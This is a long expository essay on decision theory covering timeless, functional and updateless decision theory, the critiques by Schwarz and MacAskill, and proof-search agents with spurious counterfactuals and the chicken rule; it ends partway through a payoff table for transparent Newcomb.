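The first addition does not involve agents. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected every transistor in both and knows that they work. She hasn't done the multiplication, but a reliable source tells her the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168.

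In an ordinary causal graph, the calculators match because they have a common cause, such as the factory that made them. Once the observer has fully inspected both devices, knowing about the factory gives her no further information about what they will show, so the graph implies that the two screens are independent. Since each has a 0.5 chance of showing 669,186, there should be a 0.25 chance that the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186 while the one on Neptune shows 669,168, and a bet paying $100 in that event should be worth $25. Yudkowsky points out that a sensible person wouldn't pay ten cents for it.

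He therefore adds a node for the result of the calculation itself:

```
factory -> Mongolian calculator -> Mongolian screen
factory -> Neptunian calculator -> Neptunian screen
result of 678 × 987 -> Mongolian screen
result of 678 × 987 -> Neptunian screen
```

A model of two dice rolls doesn't need a node like this, because if the observer knew everything about the rolls' physical causes, she would learn nothing more about one result by seeing the other. With the calculators, she already knows the physical facts and is uncertain only about what follows from them. Someone who knew every logical consequence of her own beliefs would not need the extra node.

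Yudkowsky says the new arrows describe how the observer's uncertainty behaves, since if she learned the product from a pocket calculator, she would know what both screens will show. He denies that the arrows represent a Platonic number causing a screen to light up. He also distinguishes an algorithm such as multiplication, which has many possible outputs, from a computation such as 678 × 987, which has only one because its inputs are fixed.

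### The agent's own computation

The second addition is that the agent represents her own decision as the output of a computation. Decisions have causes, though an intervention on the act can obscure this by cutting the arrows leading into it. The causes of experimenters' choices, for example, may be connected with what they are studying. If they want to know whether wetting a pavement affects the rain, they should flip a coin to decide when to pour the water, because otherwise they may keep putting it off until the rain stops.

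Yudkowsky's example is Andy, a human mind that runs on a computer. The experimenters play Andy a recording which says that they have already filled the opaque box or left it empty. Before he chooses, they copy him and his surroundings, play the copy the same recording, and fill the box according to what the copy does. Unless the hardware fails, Andy and his copy can't disagree, any more than the two calculators can. The graph for Newcomb's problem becomes

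```
output of the agent's computation -> act -> payoff
output of the agent's computation -> predictor's model of the agent
    -> forecast -> opaque box -> payoff
```

A TDT agent chooses as if she were setting the output of the abstract computation that she is carrying out. If C is the node for that output, the rule in the notation used for CDT is

```
TDT:  EU(a) = sum over outcomes o of  P(o | do(C = a)) × U(o)
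```

Intervening on C leaves the arrows out of C in place, so the new value affects both the act and the forecast. CDT intervenes on the act, which is downstream of C, so the forecast doesn't change. A causal decision theorist could still use the new graph because, as Yudkowsky says, accepting his diagrams doesn't commit anyone to his decision rule.

### From TDT to FDT

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, keeps this intervention but labels the node more exactly:

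```
FDT:  EU(a) = sum over outcomes o of  P(o | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) × U(o)
```

The node FDT(P, G, x) stands for the output of the agent's decision function given her probability distribution P, her graph G of what depends on what, and her observations x. The node's label therefore refers to the model that contains it. This is harmless because an agent can have a variable for a function's output without knowing what that output is, and a theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

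One change from TDT is that FDT is about functions. Yudkowsky began with exact copies like Andy's, although he intended to relax that requirement. FDT requires only that two processes compute the same function, even if they work differently inside, as two brands of calculator do. A predictor who uses a good mental model of the player can therefore compute the same function as the player, just as one who runs a copy does.

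In FDT, an observation determines which node the agent intervenes on, namely the one for her function's output given that observation. She does not update her probabilities on what she sees, as a CDT agent would. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if it expects the player to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing a million. The player sees the million. If her function outputs "one box" when the second box is full, she can expect $990,010, assuming that she would take both boxes if it were empty. If it outputs "both", she can expect only $11,000, because she would probably have been looking at an empty box. So she leaves the $1,000, although she can see that the million is there. For the same reason, an FDT agent would choose a box in which she can see a live bomb, in a case that the philosopher William MacAskill describes in *A Critique of Functional Decision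 Theory*.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of functional decision theory that intervenes on a whole policy, which assigns an act to every possible observation. They set it aside in the paper because they think the difference matters only when several agents are involved.

### The calculation for Newcomb's problem

An FDT player facing the standard problem has observed nothing useful, so only one node is relevant. She reasons as follows:

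1. The output of her decision function determines her act. It also determines the forecast, unless the predictor makes an error, which has a probability of 0.01.
2. She sets the output to "one box". Her act follows, and the opaque box is full unless the predictor erred, so P(full) is 0.99.
3. This supposition is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
4. She sets the output to "both". P(full) is now 0.01, and the supposition is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.
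5. The first figure is higher, so her function returns "one box", and she takes one box.

These figures are the same as EDT's. A player who can follow this argument knows that she will take one box, so she is almost certain that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she still shouldn't pick up the extra $1,000 at the last moment, since she is confident only because her function returns "one box". When she considers taking both, she supposes that it returns something else, and in that case the box is probably empty. She thinks it would be foolish to suppose a different act without also supposing a different output, given how good the predictor is at working out that output, but she doesn't think that her choice sends a signal into the past.

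### Why FDT smokes

FDT differs from EDT when the act and the outcome are correlated for some other reason. Nothing in the smoking lesion case computes the agent's decision, so her graph has an arrow from her function's output to her act but none to the lesion or the cancer.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent doesn't know whether the lesion has made her like smoking, so she can't tell which of two decision functions controls her act. Suppose half the population has the lesion, she is in fact running the function of someone who likes smoking, and she would refrain if she didn't have the lesion. Setting this function's output to "smoke" is worth 0.5 × $11,000 + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,500. Setting it to "refrain" is worth 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,000. The probability of a lesion is 0.5 in both sums, so smoking has the higher value and she smokes. The difference is $500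 rather than the full $1,000 because, as far as she knows, there is an even chance that the other function controls her act, in which case this one's output makes no difference.

We can compare the three theories by the chance of the large prize that each assigns to the two options. The large prize is the million in Newcomb's problem and escaping cancer in the lesion problem. CDT's figures are based on the assumption that half the opaque boxes are full and half the population has the lesion.

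| | One-box | Two-box | Refrain | Smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| CDT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| FDT | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Nozick asked one-boxers to say what distinguishes Newcomb's problem from cases like this one. Yudkowsky thinks this is a good question, and he answers it with an argument that a causalist can check by her own rule. In his version of the lesion case, a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses, though the gum itself gives some protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die, compared with 8% and 11% among people without it. A CDT agent who can bind herself in advance will bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, because that causes the predictor to fill the box. She has no reason to bind herself to avoiding gum, because no resolution will change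 her genes.

A causalist can accept all of this and still take both boxes. She only has to say that the time for binding herself has passed. But she can't then say that the two problems are alike in every respect that matters to a CDT agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the smoking lesion as a confused example, so a cleaner case is useful. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray hits her brain and makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be strong evidence of a cosmic ray. If she follows EDT, she therefore values the $100 option at about −$900 and takes the $1, which makes her belief about herself correct. An FDT agent with the same belief sets her function's output to "$100", leaves the probability of a cosmic ray unchanged, and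 takes the $100, as does a CDT agent.

FDT also agrees with CDT that the agent should not pay the $1,000 requested in the letter about termites, but for a different reason. Suppose there are termites and the agent refuses to pay. A CDT agent thinks that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and still have had termites, although this would make the infallible predictor wrong. An FDT agent thinks that if she had paid, the predictor would not have sent the letter, but she would still have had termites.

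### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function. This relates a player to her predictor, but not a smoker to her lesion. A CDT agent supposes a different act and lets whatever the act causes change with it, while an FDT agent supposes a different output of the function and lets whatever subjunctively depends on that output change.

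Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever a calculator displays, what she writes depends on the calculation both causally and subjunctively. But a coincidental match does not create subjunctive dependence. If her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, she could have bought a green one without changing the colour of the one in Tokyo.

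The relation does not require a common cause either, although most calculators on Earth share some history. If humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still give the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048. The dependence can also be imperfect. If one calculator displays 7,336, the other almost certainly will too, but a cosmic ray could make it display something else.

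This relation gives FDT an answer to two cases that were awkward for CDT. In the first, two copies of a program each hold a token worth $100 to its holder and $200 to the other player. Both acts depend on one function, and its output is worth $200 if it is "give" and $100 if it is "keep", so both copies give their tokens away. In the second, Death has predicted the agent's choice, and she expects to die in whichever city her function selects. Staying in Damascus is worth nothing to her, and fleeing costs $1,000. If someone offers her the truly random coin for $1, she buys it, because using it is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 minus the price and half the cost of the journey, or $499,499.

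### The missing method

If a function returns "one box" on some input, it does so as a matter of logic. Supposing that it returns "both" is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336, which is impossible. FDT relies on such suppositions, called logical counterfactuals. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of them, and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

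Ideally, functional decision theory would use an operation that takes any logical sentence and updates the agent's probabilities to represent a world where that sentence is true. A mathematician could use it, for example, to find how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. Since nobody knows how to define this operation in general, the theory assumes the agent already has a graph showing what depends on each function's output. She can then apply the ordinary do-operation from causal modelling to that graph.

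FDT needs a graph of subjunctive dependence, but there is no method for inferring one. Yudkowsky noted in defence of TDT that causal decision theorists also start from a graph, but Judea Pearl and others have worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that finding a similar method for subjunctive dependence is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and that it may not be possible within Pearl's framework.

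They are still fairly optimistic. Mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation must be contradictory. People often have a good idea of how someone's prediction of them depends on what they will do. And an FDT agent only needs to answer narrow questions about predictions of her own decision function.

The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks. Someone who wonders what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false doesn't know whether it is. The observer of the two calculators doesn't know the answer either, and can condition on either possibility. But an FDT player who has worked out that she one-boxes is no longer uncertain, so to consider two-boxing she must suppose something she knows to be false.

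### Why suppose a mathematical falsehood?

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, asks in *On Functional Decision Theory* why the agent should suppose anything impossible. She could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in her present situation. Since some possible agents do choose A, this is not contradictory. Those agents may not follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why that would matter. He says Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an FDT agent is certain she follows FDT, and that they hold this fixed in every supposition. He guesses they have a reason for the assumption, but complains that they don't give it.

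The paper partly answers this by considering a variant called FDT′, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used some other decision function, tries out a list of candidates and imitates the best. If her actual function is d, the predictor has forecast the output of d. When she imagines using another function while the predictor still forecasts d, her act changes but the forecast doesn't, as in CDT. For the forecast to change with her act, she has to imagine that anyone who predicts d predicts it as if d behaved differently. She then needs to know how an algorithm would behave if, impossibly, d had another output, which is the problem that FDT′ was meant to avoid.

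But this depends on how the predictor learned about the player. Suppose it scanned her yesterday. If she had been a different kind of agent then, the scan would have shown it and caused a different forecast. She can therefore make Schwarz's supposition by intervening on her earlier state, which comes before the forecast in the problem's original graph. The expected payoff is then $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, and she doesn't have to suppose any false mathematics.

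Schwarz's alternative does worse with the two token-holders. If one copy supposes that it is a different kind of agent, the other copy stays as it was, and giving away the token again looks like a loss of $100. Intervening on whoever wrote the program might fix this, but it wouldn't work for humans and aliens who had arrived at the same decision theory separately, whom Yudkowsky and Soares also want to cover. This seems to be the best reason for supposing a change in the function itself.

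Schwarz thinks that such a supposition changes too much. He imagines a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than never have existed. The man has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "no children", the man would probably not exist, so according to FDT he should have children. If he supposed only that he himself was the kind of person who has no children, his father's choice would be unaffected and he could remain happily childless.

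Several readers objected to the example. One argued that the father can't have faced the same choice, because his own existence wasn't at stake. Schwarz answered that the man needs only some reason to believe that his father did. It is hard to tell who is right without a rule for when two people's decisions are outputs of the same function on the same input, and the missing method would have to supply that rule.

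Schwarz also has three worries about impossible suppositions in general. The first comes from proofs by contradiction, in which mathematicians suppose a falsehood and accept whatever follows from it. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. So if we suppose, falsely, that FDT recommends two-boxing, it follows that the opaque box is empty and also that it contains a million dollars.

FDT's formula avoids this result because the agent intervenes on a node instead of deducing what follows from its value. The agent sets that node, recalculates the nodes downstream of it and leaves the rest of mathematics unchanged. Which nodes change then depends entirely on where the arrows are drawn, and the formula includes no rule for drawing them. FDT therefore needs a separate explanation of why the forecast is downstream of the player's output while the sum of 7 and 5 is not.

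The second worry is that the supposition makes an agent's beliefs violate the usual laws of probability. She presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which entails her function's real output, while supposing that the output is different. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected utility maximisation from simpler constraints on preference and belief, applies to FDT. Schwarz doubts it, because the theorem assumes that an agent's beliefs still obey the laws of probability under a supposition.

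Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, replied to a similar point in his comments on MacAskill's critique. He cited logical induction, a way for an agent to assign something like probabilities to mathematical claims without being certain of everything that follows from what it knows. He added that logical induction has so far produced only a kind of conditioning on logical facts, which is closer in spirit to EDT. If so, it helps with the incoherence but does not provide the counterfactuals that FDT needs.

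Demski also argued that CDT can't avoid the problem, because physics is mathematics and so physical counterfactuals are mathematical ones. Another reader pointed out that one can say what happens in a dynamical system if its state suddenly changes, and Demski withdrew the argument.

Schwarz's third worry is that "FDT returns A for this problem" isn't about any particular time or place. Suppose FDT actually returns B here and B′ for another problem. When the agent supposes that it returns A here, may she assume that it still returns B′ there? If not, she might choose an act in one situation because of the benefits of a different act in another. Yudkowsky and Soares want some such connections. They say that an agent who dislikes exercise should go to the gym this week because next week's decision will be relevantly similar, and she can expect to make it the same way. They have no general test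 for which decisions are similar enough.

### Which function does a process compute?

MacAskill raises a more basic problem. Working out what would change along with a function's output requires knowing which physical processes compute that function, and he argues that there is no objective fact about which ones do.

MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that are identical, except that the foreign one prints a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 2 + 3, the ordinary calculator displays 5 and the foreign one displays −5. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and reports the negative of the answer. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, it computes the same function as the ordinary calculator and writes the result differently. MacAskill thinks that nothing about the devices themselves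 determines which function the foreign one computes. He thinks that, in the same way, whether a predictor's simulation of a player computes the same function as she does depends on how the simulation is interpreted, so FDT recommends one-boxing on one interpretation and two-boxing on another.

One reader answered that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a simple translation turns the outputs of one into those of the other. If a simulation of the player ends with the words "une boîte", that output corresponds to her taking one box. The simulation may run faster than she does or use more electricity, but these differences don't matter because they don't affect what goes into the box.

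The point about the calculators seems right. FDT needs the forecast to depend on the player's output, and it can do so even with the sign reversed. Suppose the player's program prints 1 for one-boxing, the predictor's machine prints −1 whenever her program would print 1, and the predictor fills the box on seeing −1. If she supposes that her program prints 1, the box is still full. The payoffs are the same whether the machine is described as computing her function or its negative.

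MacAskill has a more serious point about translations in general. On most accounts of physical computation, a process computes a function if some mapping connects its physical states with the steps of the computation. If any mapping will do, a great many processes compute a great many functions. Some part of the US economy might happen to match FDT's algorithm. An agent who supposed a different output would then also have to suppose a different economy, and the change in the economy could easily matter more to her than what is in the boxes.

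Telling the agent to use the mapping relevant to the problem doesn't help here, because subjunctive dependence was supposed to determine what is relevant. Demski agrees that a good account must rule out matches like this one. In the meantime, he suggests that logical counterfactuals may be subjective, like a Bayesian's probabilities, so that they are part of an agent's model of the problem rather than something she discovers in the world. He accepts that more indeterminacy is still worse than less. He also thinks that anyone who believes consciousness is a matter of computation already needs there to be facts about which computations are happening.

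One could rule out many accidental matches by requiring the mapping to work also for inputs the process never received. A few years of economic data might match one run of the player's program but would probably fail this test, whereas a working simulation of her would pass. A predictor who goes only by the player's nationality or past behaviour would also fail. MacAskill argues separately that with such a predictor, FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem.

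## Updateless decision theory: a world program that calls the agent

Functional decision theory needs a graph with an arrow from the agent's decision function to the forecast, and nobody has a general method for drawing one. Updateless decision theory (UDT) instead starts with a program that computes the agent's payoff. The agent studies the program's code to find out how the payoff depends on what the agent returns.

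### Newcomb's problem in five lines

With a perfect predictor, the whole problem is a short program:

```
def world():
    forecast = agent()
    opaque = 1000000 if forecast == 1 else 0
    choice = agent()
    return opaque + (1000 if choice == 2 else 0)
```

Here agent() is the player's program, which returns 1 to take only the opaque box and 2 to take both. The first call is the prediction, the second is the choice, and world() returns the payoff in dollars. Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer, used a program of this kind in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010).

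Since agent() is deterministic and takes no input, both calls return the same number. If that number is 1, world() returns 1,000,000, and if it is 2, world() returns 1,000. The program could return 1,001,000 only if someone replaced one call and left the other alone. The program can model a predictor who is right 99% of the time by returning an average that gives a correct forecast a weight of 0.99 and a wrong one a weight of 0.01. It then returns 990,000 if agent() returns 1 and 11,000 if agent() returns 2.

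The program world() takes no parameters, so its output never varies and a UDT agent has no input to adjust. Vladimir Nesov, who worked on these ideas with Slepnev, drew attention to this in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010). Although the program's output is already determined, the agent can control it, but only because the agent's own code is part of what determines it.

### Dai's rule

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed the theory in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code S and an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and it must choose an output Y. The problem is to work out what S should be, so "run S" is not an answer.

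Dai asks what would follow if S returned Y on input X instead of some other output Z. Any program that calls S with input X would receive Y, and one can trace how this changes the rest of that program's run. Programs that call a related program, S′, would also be affected. S′ might be written differently from S but always give the same output, or it might return only the first bit of S's output. Dai calls these further effects logical consequences. He treats the physical universe as another program that contains S.

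The rule then has four steps:

1. The agent starts with a list of world programs that it cares about, and a utility function over their execution histories, meaning everything that happens as they run.
2. When it receives X, it considers each possible output Y and estimates how likely the various histories are if S returns Y on input X.
3. It uses these estimates to calculate the expected utility of each Y.
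4. It returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

```
UDT:  EU(Y) = sum over histories E of  P_Y(E) × U(E)
```

Here E gives one history for each program on the list, and P_Y(E) is the probability of E supposing that S returns Y. Dai didn't know how an agent should arrive at these probabilities, since they concern the consequences of a mathematical fact. He listed this as an open problem and assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies them. A second open problem is how to translate someone's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

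The theory is "updateless" because the agent never uses X to revise the probabilities of the world programs. It can still learn from experience. In one of Dai's examples, the agent watches balls being drawn one at a time from an urn that starts with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, it states a probability that the next ball is red, and a logarithmic rule scores its statements. The function from past draws to statements with the best average score gives the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. The agent therefore says 1/2 at first and 4/9 after seeing a red ball, as would a Bayesian who updated on every draw.

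The two methods disagree in counterfactual mugging, another of his examples. An agent has $100. If a fair coin lands heads, a predictor asks for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts the agent would have handed over the money on heads. The agent learns that the coin landed heads. An agent who updates on this sees only a loss of $100 and refuses. A UDT agent still counts the run in which the coin lands tails. If the predictor is perfect, the UDT agent hands over the money, because returning "give" on heads has an expected value of 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way.

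### Searching for proofs

Slepnev's post replaces the mathematical intuition with something a computer could actually run. His agent has the source code of both agent() and world(). It also has a formal system, a set of axioms and rules in which a machine can check proofs. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is strong enough to describe how programs run. The agent does the following:

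1. It searches through all proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u".
2. It records each pair of a and u that it finds.
3. When the search ends, it returns the a from the pair with the highest u.

In Newcomb's problem, the useful proofs are easy. If agent() = 1, the forecast and the choice are both 1, so the opaque box holds 1,000,000, the last line adds nothing, and world() = 1,000,000. If agent() = 2, the opaque box is empty and the last line adds 1,000, so world() = 1,000. Neither proof requires analyzing the code of agent(). The agent finds both proofs and returns 1.

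This looks too simple, because one of the two theorems has a false antecedent. In the logic of these proofs, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. The agent returns 1, so "if agent() = 2, then world() = 5,000,000" is true. If the agent found a proof of that statement, it would take both boxes.

One of Slepnev's readers explained why the agent won't find such a proof. If it did, five million would be the highest figure on its list, so it would return 2. The antecedent would then be true, and world() would have to equal both 5,000,000 and 1,000. The formal system would have proved a contradiction, so if arithmetic is consistent, the proof doesn't exist.

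A proof that undervalued one-boxing would fail for a similar reason. If the system proved both that one-boxing pays $42 and that it pays $1,000,000, it could conclude that agent() is not 1. It could then prove that one-boxing pays any amount, including a billion dollars. The agent would find that proof too, if its length limit allowed the extra steps, and would return 1.

The agent can't go through this argument itself to prove that it will return 1, which would let it prove nonsense about what happens if it returns 2. The argument assumes that the formal system is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. A proof in arithmetic can establish what agent() returns by tracing its entire run, but that run includes the whole search, so the proof is too long for the search to reach.

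So the agent has complete information about itself, considers two options, and never derives the fact that one of them is impossible. Slepnev offers this as an account of what it means that a deterministic program "could" do something. It is also a partial reply to Schwarz's worry that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. FDT avoids the worry by intervening on a node, whereas Slepnev's agent reasons from the falsehood and relies on being unable to derive the absurd conclusions.

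A reader asked what the search adds to the much simpler method of replacing every call to agent() with a constant, running the program, and picking the constant with the best result. Slepnev conceded that it adds little. The exception is a world program in which the predictor runs some agent2() that looks nothing like agent() but provably returns the same value. The search will then find a proof that uses this equivalence, even if nobody tells the agent that agent2() is relevant.

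Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, count this as an important advantage over a graph. Any proof the agent finds must already identify every copy of the agent in the world. FDT lacked a way to find these copies, and proof search provides one only for predictors about whom one can prove something. If a predictor forms a rough impression of the player's character, there may be no theorem connecting the forecast with the player's output. Soares and Fallenstein accept that proof search has difficulty when the world is random or when arithmetic is too weak to supply the proofs.

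An agent that replaces proofs with a reliable source of true statements can still choose badly, as another comment on Slepnev's post shows. Suppose world() returns 1,000 if agent() = 1 and 5 otherwise. A malicious adviser tells the agent that if it returns 1 it will get 1, and that if it returns 2 it will get 5. The agent returns 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than it would have got by returning 1. Both of the adviser's statements were true, the first because its antecedent was false.

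### Proofs that make themselves true

A proof can mislead an agent in the same way the adviser can. The standard illustration is the 5-and-10 problem, in which an agent can take $5 or $10 and keeps what it takes. Suppose that, for each act, the agent searches for proofs and stops at the first payoff it can prove, unlike the agent in the last section. The agent ought to take the $10.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, derives the failure from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. According to Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can also prove P. The argument runs as follows:

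1. The system proves that if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and the agent finds this proof.
2. Suppose the system also proves that the agent takes the $5.
3. Then it proves that the agent doesn't take the $10. It therefore proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0", because the antecedent is false.
4. The agent finds this proof before it finds any proof that the $10 is worth $10. It compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5.
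5. So if the system proves that the agent takes the $5, the agent does take the $5. The system can follow steps 1 to 4, so it proves this conditional.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves that the agent takes the $5. If the system proves only truths, the agent takes the $5.

No step contains a mistake. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" is true because the agent takes the $5, and the agent takes the $5 because it has proved that conditional. Researchers call such a conditional a spurious counterfactual.

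Step 4 requires the system to know the order in which the agent searches. If every agent could use this argument, an agent could also prove that it takes the $10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent. Slepnev's original agent has some protection because it looks at every proof up to its limit and keeps the highest payoff. But he came to dislike the limit, which he called a magic constant, because a programmer can't determine from the world program how large it should be. Without a limit, an exhaustive search never ends, and an agent that stops early may stop at a spurious proof.

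Benja Fallenstein first noticed the danger. Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012) in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, then constructed an agent that fails in this way. World() returns 5 if the agent does act 1 and 10 otherwise. The agent checks a proof supplied by a separate program and acts on it if it validly proves that some act is best. The separate program looks only for a proof of one statement, X: "if the agent does act 1, it gets 5, and if it doesn't, it gets at most 5".

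If X is provable, the program finds the proof and gives it to the agent. The agent checks it, does act 1 and gets 5. That makes the first half of X true, and the second half is true because its antecedent is false. So if X is provable, X is true. The formal system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves X. The agent therefore receives a valid proof and gives up half the money, which more careful checking wouldn't have prevented.

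Nesov commented that the proof-finder differs from an ordinary one only in rejecting natural proofs. cousin_it describes how a programmer could cause the same problem by accident. Suppose world() performs a long calculation before it returns the 10. A genuine proof that the other act is better has to follow the calculation, whereas the spurious proof can ignore it and stay short. A programmer might sensibly tell the agent to start with the acts that are likely to have short proofs, and the agent could then find the spurious proof first.

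### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov suggested a remedy in April 2011, and Slepnev published a version of it that December in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent gets a new first step:

1. If the formal system proves that the agent does not do some act a, do a at once.
2. Otherwise, for each act a, find a u such that the system proves "if agent() = a, then world() = u".
3. Return the act with the highest u.

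The first step is the chicken rule, named after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If the system proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent immediately takes it, which makes the proved statement false. A system that proves only truths therefore never proves such a statement, so the rule is never triggered.

With this rule, the system still proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. If it also proved that one-boxing pays $42, it could prove that the agent doesn't one-box. The agent would then one-box under the first step, and the system would have proved a falsehood. So each act has exactly one provable payoff, and the agent takes one box. In the 5-and-10 problem, the spurious proof fails at step 4, because an agent that proved it doesn't take the $10 would take the $10.

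The search in this version has no length limit. To avoid searching forever for proofs that don't exist, the agent consults a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always tell whether a program will eventually stop. Consulting the oracle also prevents the formal system from proving what the agent returns by tracing its run, as it could for an ordinary program. Assuming this device gives Slepnev a clear standard of success, since the agent always returns the act that its formal system proves best, if there is one.

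Benson-Tilsen shows that the kind of agent in his paper can hardly do without the rule. His agent also has an oracle, and it tests possible payoffs for each act in a fixed order, keeping the first one it can prove. If it starts by testing whether taking the $5 is worth $5 and whether taking the $10 is worth $0, then by his theorem it takes the $5. The only order that guarantees the best result in every problem starts with the highest possible payoff for every act. Testing in this order amounts to playing chicken, because if the system proved that the agent wouldn't do some act, the agent would credit that act with the highest payoff, and its choice would contradict the system.

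An agent that follows the rule gives up some self-knowledge. Its own formal system can't prove which action it will choose, even when the choice is obvious to an onlooker. Benson-Tilsen finds this unappealing and is unsure whether a UDT agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* raises a more practical difficulty. An agent might always picture a number just before selecting it, and at no other time. A brain scan could then show that the agent is about to take the $5. If the agent could turn the scan into a proof that it won't take the $10, the chicken rule would require it to take the $10. An agent can therefore follow the rule only if such evidence never amounts to proof, which is a strange requirement for a theory of rational choice to place on the agent's brain.

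The chicken rule also fits badly with probabilities, which any realistic agent needs. A probabilistic UDT agent would condition on the statement that its program returns a. If it is certain that its program returns something else, that statement has probability zero and the agent can't condition on it. EDT has the same problem. The obvious probabilistic counterpart of the chicken rule is to immediately perform any act that has probability zero. In the framework Benson-Tilsen considers, that might only make the act's probability infinitesimal.

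The remedy doesn't extend to judgements about other agents either. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always returns "Low" in a problem where High, Medium and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. If someone uses proof search to find the best output for this program, the system easily proves that the program doesn't return Medium, and therefore that if it returned Medium, the outcome would be worth 3. The search may then select Medium as the best choice. Nobody can block the proof by threatening to return Medium, because the program will return Low regardless. Slepnev had said from the start that his method explains only an agent's suppositions about itself.

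UDT also does badly in a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev. A human and a UDT agent who can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that UDT agents are excellent predictors, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. Because of its skill at prediction, the agent gets only $1 while the human gets $9. Similar trouble arises when the agent faces a predictor it can simulate.

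### Choosing a policy

Dai's 2009 rule picks an output for the input the agent has actually received. He assumed that choosing each output well would produce the best overall pattern of outputs, but in 2010 he found that it might not.

Suppose two copies of a program are in separate rooms. One receives the number 1 as input and the other receives 2. Each must press button A or button B, and they win a prize only if they press different buttons. The copy that receives 1 evaluates what would happen if its program returned A on input 1. That depends on what the program returns on input 2, which is equally unsettled, so neither button looks better. If the program breaks ties alphabetically, both copies press A and lose.

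Dai's solution was to have the agent choose a whole policy instead of a single output. Two of the four possible policies win: "A on seeing 1, B on seeing 2" and the reverse. Both copies compare the policies and break the tie in the same way, so they choose the same policy and win the prize.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the revised rule, known as UDT1.1, as a formula. Let f be a policy, and let M(f, E) be the probability that the agent's mathematical intuition assigns to the histories E if its program implements f. Then

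```
UDT1.1:  EU(f) = sum over histories E of  M(f, E) × U(E)
```

The agent finds the f with the highest value, and only then looks up what f prescribes for the input X. Finding f doesn't involve X, so the agent needs to do it only once.

Soares and Fallenstein give a general argument for choosing policies. An agent that chooses a policy can always pick the one it would have followed by updating on each observation, so it can never do worse than an updating agent when both are judged before any observation arrives. The updating agent can't always imitate the policy-chooser. A critic may reasonably ask why an agent should keep judging from that point of view once it has made an observation, and the answer matters a great deal in one variant of Newcomb's problem.

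### When both boxes are transparent

This is the variant in which an FDT player leaves the $1,000 behind although she can see the million. The predictor fills the second box only if it expects her to do so. With a perfect predictor, the world program is

```
def world():
    forecast = agent("full")
    second = 1000000 if forecast == 1 else 0
    choice = agent("full" if second > 0 else "empty")
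    return second + (1000 if choice == 2 else 0)
```

There are two possible observations and two acts, so the player has four policies to choose from. Let the predictor again be right 99% of the time about what she would do on seeing the million. If she would leave the $1,000, the second box is full with probability 0.99, and if she would take it, the second box is full with probability 0.01. The expected payoffs are:

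| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Calculation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 | $990,000 |
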